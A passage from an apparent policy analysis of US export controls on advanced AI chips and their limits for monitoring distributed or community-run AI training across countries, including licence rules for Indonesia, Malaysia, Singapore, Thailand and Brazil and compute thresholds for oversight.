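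Identifying the customer is a further obstacle. If a Chinese company organised a large run and paid contributors in Europe to take part, their chips would be working for a restricted company, and Katten's reading suggests that the rule would cover them. A European data centre could check the contributor who rents its machines but would have to learn about the run from that contributor. If no company organised the run, as in the hypothetical permissionless network discussed earlier, there might be no restricted company receiving computing power. A Chinese participant would receive the weights, which the United States no longer controls as a category, rather than access to other people's chips. The rule also refers to companies, so private individuals in China who joined such a network might fall outside it.

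Chips in a US data centre have not left the country, so the rule does not by its terms apply to computing power rented there, according to National Law Review. American contributors to a Chinese company's training run would be outside the rule, although other US restrictions might apply to them.

A different part of the rule has more effect on small owners. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of purpose or quantity, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries where such requirements now apply regardless of the user. A supplier would need a licence to sell a few H100 servers to a start-up in Kuala Lumpur that wanted to join a training run, but generally would not need one to sell them to a similar start-up in Berlin. Because the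 control applies at the point of sale, BIS does not have to find out which run the chips later join. The control does not recover chips that buyers already own, though reselling them within one of the five countries would require a licence.

### What one country can do alone

The United States could introduce these controls without anyone's consent because it claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. It can also put pressure on other governments. Legal 500 reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. The United States has less influence over chips that Chinese companies design and make at home, and those chips will matter more as Chinese production improves.

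A single government can also change its policy. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. A Chinese developer that expects controls to loosen has less reason to spread its training over an inefficient network of foreign-owned chips, but uncertainty about future policy also makes the controls a poor basis for long-term monitoring.

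Monitoring needs more international agreement when governments want to see smaller sites. Much of the information about frontier runs could come from the dozen or so companies that Heim and Pilz had in mind. Many are American, so the United States could use its own law to require them to share customer information. The 12 million TPP limit is harder to apply because it depends on records kept by foreign data centres. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is 47 times lower. To enforce it, governments would have to find small clusters in universities, offices and rented server rooms worldwide, and no country can inspect those outside its territory without permission.

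In controlling a community run, a lack of cooperation between governments would probably matter more than a lack of technology. Each government could require registration and order contributors in its own country to stop. But if a run had nodes in five countries and one government refused to act, the nodes there could continue from the latest weights. Training would be slower with fewer nodes, and whether they could finish would depend largely on how many more chips they could get.
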